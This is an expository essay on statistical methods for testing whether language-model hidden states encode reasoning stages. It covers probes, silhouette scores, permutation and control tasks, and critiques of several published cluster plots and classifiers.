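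The best linear classifier again places its boundary midway between the averages, now 5 standard deviations from each, so it errs about 3 times in 10 million. The silhouette score can be low even when the classifier is almost always right, because the score is based on distances that include noise from all 4,096 directions, while the classifier uses only the direction between the averages.

If we plot these states with that line as the horizontal axis and any perpendicular direction as the vertical axis, the silhouette score of the plotted points is about 0.82. Both scores are correct, but only the 0.006 is computed from distances between the full hidden states.

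The distance between two steps is only weak evidence of whether they share a stage here. Squared distances within a stage have a standard deviation of about 181, and a difference in stage adds only 100. A planning step is closer to another random planning step than to a random calculation step only about 67% of the time. With 1,000 steps in each stage, however, about 84% of a step's 30 nearest neighbours would share its stage. A t-SNE plot may still look partly mixed, depending on the number of steps and the perplexity.

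A low silhouette doesn't rule out clusters either. The scikit-learn documentation page *Clustering* notes that distances become inflated in very high dimensions and suggests running PCA before *k*-means. That would work well here, since the variance is 26 along the line between the averages and 1 in every other direction. With 1,000 steps per stage, *k*-means on the first two components should recover the stages almost perfectly. But if topic and position varied more than stage, as in the earlier three-direction example, PCA could discard the difference between stages.

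The error rate of 3 in 10 million also assumes that the classifier knows the two averages. In practice it must estimate them. If it uses *N* labelled steps, half from each stage, in *p* dimensions, and the true averages are *D* apart, its accuracy on new steps is about

Φ(*D*² / 2√(*D*² + 4*p*/*N*))

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

| Labelled steps | Error, averages 10 apart | Error, averages 4 apart |
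|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002% | 8% |
| No limit | 0.00003% | 2% |

A probe that fails when trained on 100 steps may therefore succeed when trained on 1,000. These figures assume independent steps and equal noise in all directions. Real probes must also learn which directions are noisy, and they usually need more data.

### Splitting the data

As with LDA, the training and test steps should come from different problems. The usual method is to divide the problems into five groups, or folds, and test on each with a probe trained on the other four.

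Splitting by problem does not always change the results much. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used probes to predict how a model would continue after its chain of thought was altered, and keeping each question within one fold changed the results by at most 2 percentage points. But researchers have to try both splits to find out. *ROM* (2026), a paper on stopping models from overthinking, keeps each response in one fold. That is enough if each problem has only one response; otherwise, responses to the same problem could end up on opposite sides of the split.

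Classes also need to be balanced, at least in training. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, only 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were positive on average. The researchers randomly discarded negative states to balance the training set, but tested on all the states in their natural proportions. *LUMOS* (2026), which studies what models know, avoids the imbalance by pairing one correct answer with one incorrect answer for every question. A study of stages could similarly take equal numbers of planning and calculation steps from each trace, which would also prevent a probe from scoring higher by detecting which problem a step came from.

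Choosing the layer on separate data, as recommended earlier, is straightforward. *LUMOS* selects the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set, then uses it on the test set. The penalty that keeps a probe's weights small can be chosen on separate data too. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* sets aside 30% of its questions for testing and typically uses a fifth of the rest to choose the penalty. When there are few problems, nested cross-validation wastes less data. With five folds, the researcher tests on each fold in turn, using settings chosen by cross-validation within the other four.

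A different kind of task is a harder test still for a probe. The Llama probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* averaged an AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from the task they were trained on, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. A study that split its questions into training and test sets but used one task at a time would have reported only the 0.84.

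### Intervals

Treating steps from the same trace as independent also makes results look more precise than they are. If each trace has 20 steps and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.3, then 2,000 steps contain about as much information as 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 300 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignores this correlation would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.6.

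The researcher can instead draw whole problems at random with replacement, recalculate the AUROC, and repeat this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the trained probe's AUROC. To include the uncertainty from training, the researcher must also retrain the probe on resampled training problems. The spread across five cross-validation folds is a useful check on stability, but it can't replace this resampling because any two of the five training sets share most of their problems.

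When a study compares two predictors, it should report an interval for the difference between their scores. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether its eventual answer would be correct. Hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.758, and simple features of the text gave 0.515. The difference was 0.243, with a 95% interval from 0.129 to 0.365. Only 45 of the 412 answers tested were incorrect, which helps explain why the interval is so wide. A study with thousands of steps, only 45 of them checks, would have much the same problem.

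### Shuffled labels

A permutation test shows what score the same procedure would give if the labels had no connection to the individual steps. The researcher shuffles the labels *M* times, each time repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and recording the score. If *m* of the shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the *p*-value is (*m* + 1)/(*M* + 1).

A permutation test should shuffle the step labels only within each trace. Suppose checks make up 40% of the steps in hard problems and 10% in easy ones, with equal numbers of steps from each. A probe that distinguishes hard problems from easy ones, but has no information about individual steps, will score an AUROC of 0.70 for detecting checks. Shuffling labels across the whole data set gives scores around 0.5, so the probe appears to detect checks. Shuffling within traces preserves the number of checks in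 each problem and gives scores around 0.70, the same as the probe's, which shows that the probe has found nothing about individual steps.

Neighbouring steps often have the same stage, and shuffling the labels freely breaks up these runs. A circular shift moves every label in a trace along by the same number of steps and wraps the last ones round to the start, which keeps almost all the runs intact. This works best on long traces, because short ones allow only a few different shifts.

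A small *p*-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but it does not show what the probe detected. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. The probe was 100% accurate, and none of 5,000 shuffles matched that accuracy (*p* < 0.0002). But each type of reasoning came from a different data set, so a probe that recognised only the data set would have given the same result.

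### Control tasks

A control task replaces the real labels with random ones that a probe can still learn from some simple feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using parts of speech. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "train" might be labelled a verb in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

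They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is poor evidence that it extracted more grammatical information, since it was also much better at memorising arbitrary tags.

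Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the identity of each word easier to read.

Control tasks, which Barez and colleagues summarise as random labels for the inputs, must assign those labels consistently. If every step received an independent random label, no probe could do better than chance on new steps, however well it memorised. For reasoning stages, a researcher could assign each opening word a random stage, so that every step beginning with "Wait" might count as planning and every step beginning with "First" as checking. A high score on this control would mean that the probe can easily detect the opening word.

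*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* adapted the method to test how much of its result came from position in the chain, using two controls. The first gave every state at a given position the same random label. The second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position in different questions, which kept the success rate at each position but removed any connection between a label and its particular state. Average AUROC for the Llama probes was 0.836 on the real labels, 0.615 on the first control and 0.552 on the second. The hidden states therefore contained information about position, but position explained only a small part of the result.

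High control accuracy does not always mean that the probe memorised the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts parts of speech by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that the representation contains no information about random labels. If a hidden state identifies the word, it contains everything needed to look up that word's random tag. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states. A low value is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that the real information is missing.

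### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Some studies cluster the hidden states first and then test whether the clusters differ. That test almost always gives a significant difference, even if the data has no real clusters. Suppose we draw 1,000 numbers from one standard normal distribution and call those below zero group A and those above zero group B. The two averages are about 1.6 apart, or roughly 42 standard errors in an ordinary test. The groups differ because we defined them by the values we then compared.

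*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) demonstrated this with 2,000 data sets, each containing 100 points from a single round cloud in two dimensions. An algorithm divided each data set into three clusters, and a standard test compared the averages of two of them. The test produced far too many small *p*-values.

Splitting the sample works for probes but doesn't solve this problem. Gao and colleagues also clustered one half of the data, assigned each point in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and ran the test on that half alone. The false positives remained, because each new point's position still determined its group. For the same reason, a probe trained to predict cluster numbers from hidden states can score very well on new problems even if the clusters aren't real.

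Selective inference compares the observed difference between clusters only with differences that would have led the algorithm to the same clusters. In one example, the averages of two clusters are 4 units apart. If we slide the clusters towards each other, the algorithm still finds them until the gap falls below 2.8. The test therefore measures how surprising a gap of 4 is among gaps of at least 2.8. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) develops a similar test for *k*-means.

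The hierarchical test assumes independent points and equal noise in every direction. Hidden states from the same trace aren't independent and probably don't have equal noise, so the test's *p*-values may be wrong for reasoning steps. Comparing the clusters with stage labels taken from the text is easier. The clustering algorithm never used those labels, so the adjusted Rand index, with shuffling within traces, is a valid test of whether they match. A match wouldn't show gaps between the clusters, since cutting a continuous cloud in half can also separate early steps from late ones.

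## Published plots of reasoning stages

Three studies from 2025 each include a plot in which different kinds of reasoning step appear to occupy different regions. The plots look similar, but only the first shows the hidden states of steps.

| | Chen and colleagues (SEAL) | Zhang and colleagues (RISE) | *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B |
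| Problems | MATH-500 | 500 training problems from MATH | Two mathematics sets, one on social situations, one on linked facts |
| Each dot | The hidden state at a blank line | One entry in a learned dictionary | A list of 64 eigenvalues for a step |
| Map | t-SNE | UMAP | t-SNE |
| Source of the colours | A keyword list | GPT-5's labels for steps that use the entry | *k*-means on the same eigenvalues |
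| Numbers alongside | None for separation | Silhouettes, normalised across layers | Each cluster's average position in the trace |

### States at blank lines

Chen and colleagues drew their t-SNE map at several layers. In the early layers, the three kinds of step mix. At layer 20 of 28, execution steps barely overlap with the others, while reflection and transition steps lie close together. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kinds are "qualitatively distinguishable". The word "qualitatively" is fair, since they report no silhouette, neighbour purity or classifier score with the map. The map supports the first of the four claims, that the points look separate.

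t-SNE usually keeps close neighbours together, so, based on the map, most of a step's nearest neighbours at layer 20 are probably steps of the same kind. But some of those neighbours may come from the same trace.

Chen and colleagues suggest that reflection and transition overlap because both reconsider earlier work. The overlap could also come from the model's scores for the next word. At one blank line before a hesitation, the model may score "Wait" only slightly above "Alternatively", and at another it may do the reverse. The hidden states at those two blank lines can then be almost identical, even though the keyword list puts the steps in different classes.

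The colours may also partly reflect whether the model got the problem wrong. At the same level of difficulty, wrong answers had more steps than right ones, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reflection and transition steps. The dots for those steps therefore come disproportionately from wrong answers. Colouring the same plot by whether the answer was right would show whether right and wrong answers fall in different regions.

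### A map of dictionary entries

The RISE plot depends on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + … + *z*_D*w*_D

Each *w* is a dictionary entry, which is a direction in the activation space, and *b* is a constant vector. The number *z* in front of an entry measures how active it is in that hidden state, and most of these numbers are zero. If *ĥ* is the rebuilt state, training minimises

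‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (number of active entries)

so the network must rebuild the state accurately with as few entries as possible. Zhang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,048 entries on the hidden states at line breaks. They used no stage labels in training.

Their UMAP plot has one dot for each entry. To colour the dots, they ran steps labelled by GPT-5 through the autoencoder and highlighted the entries that became most active for each label. The entries for reflection and those for backtracking each gather in small regions of the plot. The entries for other steps are scattered, which is unsurprising because that class includes every step that is neither reflection nor backtracking.

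Dictionary entries can cluster by stage even when the steps themselves do not. Suppose every step uses one entry for its topic, with an activity of 20, and reflection steps also use a reflection entry, with an activity of 2. If the entries are perpendicular and have length 1, a reflection about geometry lies 2 units from a calculation about geometry and about 28 units from a reflection about algebra, so the steps cluster by topic. But if the dictionary holds several similar entries for reflection, they will still appear close together on a map like this one.

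Zhang and colleagues support their approach with a theorem. If hidden states are sums of a few fixed directions plus limited noise, a sparse autoencoder will recover those directions given enough data. The theorem also requires the true directions to differ, and the more alike any two of them are, the fewer can be active at once. This condition is hard to reconcile with the plot. If the reflection entries point in nearly the same direction, the theorem covers only hidden states with very few active entries. If they are only slightly more alike than the rest, UMAP has magnified a small difference. The average cosine similarity within and between the coloured groups would distinguish these cases.

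Zhang and colleagues normalised the silhouette scores across layers to make the chart easier to read. If they set the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, raw scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would give exactly the same curve as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The chart can show where separation peaks, but not how large it is or whether the raw scores were positive.

The shape of the curve is still informative. Scores generally rise with depth, dip slightly near the end and recover at the last layer. Reflection and backtracking differ only modestly from each other but much more from the remaining steps. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with different labels, so the pattern probably does not depend on the keyword list. But both studies read the same model at line breaks, so their agreement does not resolve the objection about "Wait".

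Zhang and colleagues also found that entries in this dictionary cluster by response length, again most distinctly in the middle-to-late layers. Long responses tend to contain more reflection, so the length and stage clusters may partly overlap.

### Clusters that supply their own colours

*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports "clear separation with minimal overlap" on all four of its data sets. However, the colours in its plots come from running *k*-means on the same eigenvalues that t-SNE then maps. *k*-means assigns each point to the nearest of five centres, so its clusters never overlap in the original space. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together, so the plot shows five solid patches of colour even if the points form a single cloud. This will happen on every data set, so seeing it on all four is not further evidence that the stages are separate.

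Only gaps between the patches could indicate clusters, and t-SNE can create gaps that are not in the data. The plot therefore supports the first claim only trivially, because the colours had to look separate. It also covers small instruction-tuned models that were asked to work step by step, not models trained to write long chains of thought.

The study's other diagrams show how often a trace moves from one cluster to another. Some clusters appear mostly at the start of traces and others mostly at the end, which the study presents as a sign of meaningful phases. But the eigenvalues come from a running total that can never fall, so a trace can hardly return to a cluster it has left. In the train problem, steps 3 and 5 are both calculations, but step 5's total includes two more steps, so it would tend to land in a later cluster. The method will therefore make almost any reasoning look like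 orderly progress, even when a trace returns to calculation.

In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same method to sort steps from three small models into seven clusters, which they describe as "distinct functional stages of the reasoning process". They then measured how much the pattern of similarities between a step's tokens changes from one layer to the next, and called the total over all layers the step's reasoning energy. Energy is measured separately from the clustering, so a difference in energy between clusters is not built into the method, unlike the separation of colours in the t-SNE plot.

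However, the differences are hard to interpret as properties of stages. The final cluster often has the highest energy in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B but consistently has the lowest in Phi-4-mini. If the clusters mostly reflect position in the trace, then energy varies with position, in ways that depend on the model. Step length may also contribute to the differences. The measure compares centred similarity matrices, which always match perfectly for a step of two tokens, so the step's energy is always zero. Other very short steps will also tend to score low, and steps that state an answer are often short.

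The same caution applies to "reasoning graphs", which use *k*-means to cluster hidden states. Each cluster becomes a node meant to stand for a simple operation, such as addition or subtraction, and a solution is a path through the nodes. *k*-means returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the hidden states form separate groups, so the graph is not evidence that they do.

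A more direct test of the second claim, that stages form clusters in the full space, found evidence against it. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) took hidden states from the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b as it solved mathematics problems. It compressed them with a network trained without stage labels, sorted the results into 64 clusters and merged these into 12 groups. On new traces, the sequence of groups gave a readable account of the solution. The same clustering did not give a stable account when applied to the raw hidden states, their principal components or the features from a sparse autoencoder.

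This evidence comes from one model, and "readable" is partly a matter of taste. One language model named the clusters, and others from different companies rated how well the descriptions matched. The raters were not told which method had produced each description, however, and the comparison is fairer than colouring a plot with its own clusters. The study's result for sparse autoencoders need not contradict RISE, because the study followed traces through time while RISE compared dictionary entries. The result does suggest that where stage information exists in the raw states, larger sources of variation can keep *k*-means from finding it, much as topic and position kept PCA from showing it in the earlier example.

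### Six states, first in the text and then in the model

Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, describe a chain of thought as a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a few states and moves between them. Their six states are setting up the problem, deduction, bringing in a new strategy, expressing uncertainty, backtracking and conclusion. GPT-4o-mini labelled the sentences and paragraphs of traces from three reasoning models. The diagrams show how often one label follows another and include no hidden-state data. Shahariar and colleagues state that they model the text and make no claims about internal mechanisms.

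Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues kept the title for the version they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, but made a stronger claim: that the states and the transitions between them "can be captured in the latent state of the model". The method matters a good deal here. According to a summary on a site for research notes, Papernotes' *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, the researchers trained a small neural network with the labels. It takes three hidden states at a time, two with the same label and one with a different label, and moves them until

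(distance to the same label)² + 1.1 ≤ (distance to the different label)²

The network's outputs all lie on a sphere of radius 1, where squared distances cannot exceed 4, so a margin of 1.1 is wide. A plot of these outputs would have the same weakness as an LDA plot, but worse, because a nonlinear network can separate arbitrary labels more easily than a linear projection can. Groups among the training sentences would therefore not be evidence of stages.

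The better evidence is a pair of classifiers, one for the current state and one for the next. Papernotes reports an accuracy above 90% for both, with a fifth of the data held out for testing. This bears on the third claim, that a classifier can recover a stage in new steps. The strength of the evidence depends on whether sentences from one trace could be in both the training and test sets, and on how often a trivial guess would be right. The summary omits both details. If nine sentences in ten have the same state as the sentence before, a classifier can reach 90% for the next state by predicting no change.

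Two of the six states are also defined partly by position. In the 2025 version, the labelling rules allow the label "setting up the problem" only at the beginning of a trace and "conclusion" only at the end. If a model restates the question halfway through, that sentence must get another label, such as "backtracking". A classifier could therefore recognise both states partly by detecting a sentence's position in the trace.

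### Silhouettes of 0.13 and 0.42

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Anderson (2026) reports silhouette scores on their original scale in *The Geometry of Thought*. For programming problems, the score was 0.133 with two clusters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.417 with five clusters in a 70-billion-parameter one. Anderson concludes that larger models organise code into "discrete, well-separated strategic modes". The score for legal problems rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

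Anderson computed these numbers from one hidden state per problem, taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they do not describe stages. For code, there were 164 problems and therefore 164 points at each model size, although the paper covers more than 25,000 traces. The paper's main scatter plot has eight dots, one for each combination of subject and model size, placed by silhouette score and by how consistently the traces move in a common direction.

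Even as a statement about problems, "strategic modes" goes beyond what Anderson measured. Every prompt used the same chat template, so the last token should be the same each time, and Anderson used the final layer, where the state at that token determines the first word of the reply. The states could therefore form five groups simply because the larger model has about five usual ways to begin an answer to a programming question. The model always output its highest-scoring token, so colouring the 164 points by the first word of the reply would be a quick check. The comparison of sizes has another weakness, since the models also differ in version. The smaller is from Llama 3 and the larger from Llama 3.1.

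The procedure also tends to raise the score. Anderson first reduced the states to 50 principal components, which removes some of the noise that keeps silhouettes low in the full space, then ran *k*-means with several numbers of clusters and kept the highest score. Anderson reports no comparison with data that have no clusters, which can also score well. The earlier example of 1,000 numbers from a single bell curve, cut in two at zero, has a silhouette of about 0.55 without any gap. Cutting a round cloud in 50 dimensions the same way gives about 0.01. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a clusterless cloud of the same shape could score anywhere between these values.

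*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) compares its clusters with random partitions, but the comparison is weak. It reports *k*-means silhouettes from 0.123 to 0.323, with an average of 0.204, across 40 combinations of model and problem source. In every combination, the silhouette was higher than those of all 200 random partitions with the same group sizes (*p* = 1/201). Because *k*-means forms compact groups, it will score higher than random partitions on almost any data, including a single cloud. The test shows only that the clusters are not random assignments, and the paper claims no more than that. For both studies, a better comparison would be to put the artificial cloud described for t-SNE through the same PCA and the same method of choosing the number of clusters.

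The paper finds that its clusters correspond to approaches to a solution. If individual steps also cluster by approach, a plot of stages that pools different approaches could show coloured regions that reflect the approach rather than the stage, because different approaches contain stages in different proportions, with more planning in one and more algebra in another.

### Reasoning and answering

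Hidden states separate much more clearly when the text is divided only into the chain of thought and the answer for the user, which most reasoning models separate with a special marker. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the two groups of hidden states separate along the line between their averages from about the fifth of the 32 layers onwards. Over many mathematics responses, the average position on this line flips suddenly at the marker.

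Part of the difference could come from vocabulary, since "Wait" is common in reasoning and rare in answers. Subtracting each token's average state removes this effect, and the direction between the two kinds of text stays almost the same, so a simple difference in word frequencies is an unlikely explanation. The difference could also come from the marker itself, because every token of the answer can attend to it. A component that records only whether the marker has appeared would switch at the same place.

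Planning, calculation and checking normally all come before the marker, so this result cannot show whether they differ from one another. In plots of stages, it matters mainly for the final stage. A trace from such a model may state the answer once at the end of the reasoning and again for the user. If a study labels both "final answer", that stage may separate from the others because of the change from reasoning to answering.

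### Why the layers differ

Few of these studies compared layers, and those that did used different hidden states.

| Study | What it reads | Layers examined | Where separation is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The token at a blank line | Several | Deep layers, with little overlap at layer 20 of 28 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Dictionary entries learned from line breaks | Many | Late layers, with a slight dip before the last |
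| Jeong and colleagues | The middle token of a span | All 36 | Layers 16 to 22 for six of eight operations |
| *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and Wei and colleagues | Eigenvalues from all of a step's tokens | Final only for clusters | No comparison |
| Anderson | The last token of the prompt | Final only | No comparison |

The choice of token probably explains much of the disagreement over whether stages separate best in middle or late layers. At a blank line, choosing the next word can keep separation growing until the last layers, as explained earlier. In the middle of "84 × 2.5 = 210", the model has to produce the next digit, so the last layers can fill with information about that digit while information about the operation becomes relatively weaker. The same model could therefore show both patterns at different tokens.

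The stage may also take a different form at different depths. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) reports this for reflection, tracing how a change made at one depth affects the next. The first group of layers contains a direction related to how much thinking the model will do. In a later group, probability shifts between words that mark a turning point and words that sum up. The last group affects how likely the model is to write the words of reflection itself. A probe for a general tendency to think longer could therefore work best in the first group, while a plot coloured by keyword shows the clearest separation in the last, and both results could be correct.

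The layer where separation peaks also depends on the measure. If a layer adds variation unrelated to the stage, the silhouette falls, but a classifier may be unaffected. The normalised silhouettes from Zhang and colleagues and the classifier scores from Jeong and colleagues could therefore peak at different layers even for the same hidden states.

An experiment on a single model could distinguish between these explanations. The researcher would label one set of traces, read the hidden states at the blank line before each step and at a token several words into it, and compute the silhouette and held-out AUROC for both positions at every layer. If the blank-line scores peak in late layers and the mid-step scores peak in middle layers, the choice of token explains the disagreement. If both peak at the same depth, differences between the models or the label schemes are more likely causes.

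## Ruling out wording, position and task format

A probe can identify the stage of new steps almost perfectly by detecting something that only correlates with the stage. Plans tend to come early, calculations contain digits, and the two also differ in layout if a study takes them from different data sets. Neither testing on new problems nor shuffling the labels exposes such a confound.

A researcher can test for a confound such as wording, position or task format by trying to predict the stage from the confound alone, comparing steps that share the same value of the confound, or subtracting from the hidden states whatever the confound predicts. Subtraction can also remove information about the stage.

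### Step number: a stage or a count?

Sun and colleagues got very high scores with labels that record only each step's position. They gave grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K data set to three variants of Llama 3.1 8B: the pretrained Base model, the Instruct model, and R1-Distill, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They prompted the models to begin each step with "Step" and its number. In their t-SNE plots of the hidden states just before these markers, the states for different steps overlap in early layers and separate in later ones, especially those for Steps 3, 4 and 5.

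Each step number had its own linear classifier, trained to tell it from all the others. The Step 1 classifier scored above 0.99 at every layer, and the Step 2 classifier reached that level by layer 2. The Step 5 classifier started much lower, between 0.58 for Base and 0.77 for R1-Distill at layer 0, and passed 0.90 only after layer 6. R1-Distill, the only reasoning model of the three, separated Steps 3 to 5 less well than the other two.

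A classifier can recognise Step 1 without detecting anything about reasoning. The prompt ends with "Solution:" and the model's reply normally begins with "Step 1", so the state just before that marker belongs to the end of the prompt, while the other states come after text that the model has written. R1-Distill's state before the final-answer marker already scored above 0.99 at layer 0, where a hidden state contains little besides the identity of its own token. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reasoning training, but the cause may instead be that R1-Distill writes a different token before its answer than before a new step. Printing the tokens before each marker would show whether it does.

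Sun and colleagues argue that the states must contain more than the fact that a step marker comes next, since otherwise they would all cluster together. That is right, but a count of the steps alone would separate them. To write "Step 4", the model has to track the number, which it can get from "Step 3" earlier in its trace.

They therefore tried a prompt that did not ask for numbered steps. The Instruct model still labeled its steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" in 64.5% of its answers, and used paragraphs, lines, lists or a single block in the rest. The classifiers trained on the numbered traces scored between 0.83 and 0.93 on these free-form answers at their best layers, without retraining. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.59.

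The comparison with 0.59 is too generous. Free-form answers with step markers averaged 4.6 steps, and each answer also has a state before the final answer, so any one step number accounts for at most about 18% of the states. A rule that always answers "not Step 3" would be right about 82% of the time. The classifiers scored 0.83 on Step 3 and 0.84 on Steps 2 and 4. The paper describes balancing the classes in training but not in testing, so these three scores may be barely better than such a rule would get. Balanced accuracy or AUROC would show whether the classifiers do better than the rule.

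Reporting the best layer inflates these scores too. In the free-form answers without step markers, Step 5 scored 0.88 at its best layer but 0.75 on average across layers.

The classifiers transferred better when the numbered format returned. On MATH-500 and MMLU, whose questions are quite different, the classifiers scored at least 0.98 for Steps 1 to 3 and between 0.85 and 0.92 for Steps 4 and 5. The subject matter of GSM8K is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the step numbers were again in the text, so the classifiers could have relied on them.

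The classifiers also transfer between models whose solutions differ in length, with a median of four steps for Instruct, five for R1-Distill and six for Base. This suggests that the states track absolute position rather than progress through the solution, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues conclude. When the model is about to write "Step 4", a four-step solution is three-quarters done and a six-step solution is half done. A classifier that gives both states the same label has learned the step count, or something that grows with it, such as the amount of text so far.

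Labelling the same traces by both step number and stage would make it possible to compare a classifier for position with a classifier for stage. On the train trace, a classifier for calculation should score steps 3 and 5 similarly and step 4, the check, lower, while a classifier for position should give step 4 a score between the other two.

A study of stages needs a simple baseline like the step count that Sun and colleagues used when predicting whether a final answer was correct. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.649, while features from the hidden states gave 0.852. The features still scored 0.847 after the researchers balanced the lengths of the solutions.

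### Position and word counts against hidden states

Jeong and colleagues ran such baselines for their eight operations. Their position baseline was a classifier that saw only which of 50 equal intervals of the trace a span occupied. Their wording baseline used either plain word counts or TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that appear in few spans, whichever did better. The table gives AUROC followed by AUPRC, averaged over the eight operations. Guessing would score 0.5 AUROC and about 0.125 AUPRC.

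| What the classifier used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.718 / 0.279 | 0.708 / 0.269 | 0.751 / 0.311 |
| Words only | 0.849 / 0.549 | 0.854 / 0.562 | 0.802 / 0.466 |
| Hidden states | 0.937 / 0.742 | 0.895 / 0.646 | 0.899 / 0.641 |

Hidden states beat both baselines in all three models, though words alone account for most of the improvement over guessing. But a hidden state can contain position and wording together, so the more relevant rival is a classifier that uses both. Its score can be roughly estimated. If the two sources of information were independent and their scores followed normal distributions, the combined AUROC would be

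Φ(√(*z*₁² + *z*₂²))

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the values at which Φ, the normal distribution function used earlier, equals the two separate AUROCs. This gives about 0.88 for Qwen3-8B, still well below 0.937. For Qwen2.5-7B it also gives 0.88, only about 0.01 below the hidden states. The lead over surface features may therefore be large in one model and nearly absent in another.

The average also hides the result for decomposition, the only planning operation among the eight, where the words alone gave a slightly higher AUPRC than the hidden states. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to stock phrases. The exception matters for the usual claim about planning because the evidence that hidden states contain more than word counts is weakest for this operation.

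They then tested their trained classifiers on selected spans, without retraining them:

- **Matched position.** Within each fifth of the trace, AUROC for Qwen3-8B was between 0.916 and 0.973. Some differences in position remain within a fifth, but position scored only 0.718 over the whole trace, so it cannot explain most of the separation.
- **Misleading vocabulary.** On spans containing words typical of another operation, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.919 and an AUPRC of 0.848. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse, with 0.884 and 0.789.
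- **Similar wording.** A span's score was usually closer to that of a differently worded span with the same operation than to that of a similarly worded span with another operation. The 95% interval excluded zero for five operations, but not for recall, algebraic manipulation or arithmetic computation.
- **Digits and symbols.** On 49 spans in which half to three-quarters of the tokens were digits or mathematical symbols, the average was 0.917/0.789. Arithmetic computation did worst, at 0.816/0.510.

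The misleading-vocabulary test is weaker than it looks, because a span can contain both misleading and helpful words. "First find how long the journey takes, then add that to 9:40" contains the misleading word "add", which suggests arithmetic, but also the helpful words "First" and "then". Jeong and colleagues don't report a word counter's score on these spans, so the spans may not be hard for it.

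They also compared the hidden states of identical tokens across operations. For several pairs of operations, they took tokens common in both, such as "the", "of", "so" and "is", and plotted their states along the directions for the two operations. The states mixed in early layers, separated in middle and later ones, and mixed again somewhat at the end. The token itself can't cause this separation, but the preceding words can, because attention can bring information about them into the hidden state. For example, "the" follows different words in "the area of a circle is" and "the final answer is".

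The separation appears even without LDA, but it depends on which hidden states the researcher uses. As reported earlier, Qwen3-8B scored 0.938 with PCA alone when each span's states were averaged, with an AUPRC of 0.716. In the paper's results for individual operations at the same layers, the scores with LDA average 0.966/0.835, so LDA helps. At the middle token, PCA alone gave 0.873/0.583 for Qwen3-8B and 0.793/0.424 for Gemma4-31B. Gemma's result is below its word-only score, but this comparison puts the hidden states at some disadvantage because the middle token comes before half of the words that the word counter can use.

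Two further results make a fault in the procedure less likely. For Qwen3-8B, 14 of the 608 questions appeared in both the training and test sets, but the classifiers also scored 0.938/0.764 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.948/0.799 on MATH-500 without retraining. When Jeong and colleagues applied the method to five kinds of discourse in *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, such as questions, assertions and speculation, the average across layers was only 0.551/0.260, compared with 0.936/0.752 for the reasoning operations. The method therefore does not separate every set of labels that GPT-5 assigns. However, the discourse labels may be vaguer than the reasoning labels, and a human check could rule this out only if it measured agreement on both sets.

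### Labels that come from the text

GPT-5 assigned the operation labels by reading the traces, so a sufficiently good reader could recover them from the text alone. Apart from rounding differences, the same model produces the same hidden states whenever it processes the same tokens. Any information a hidden state contains about a step therefore follows from the text so far and the model's weights.

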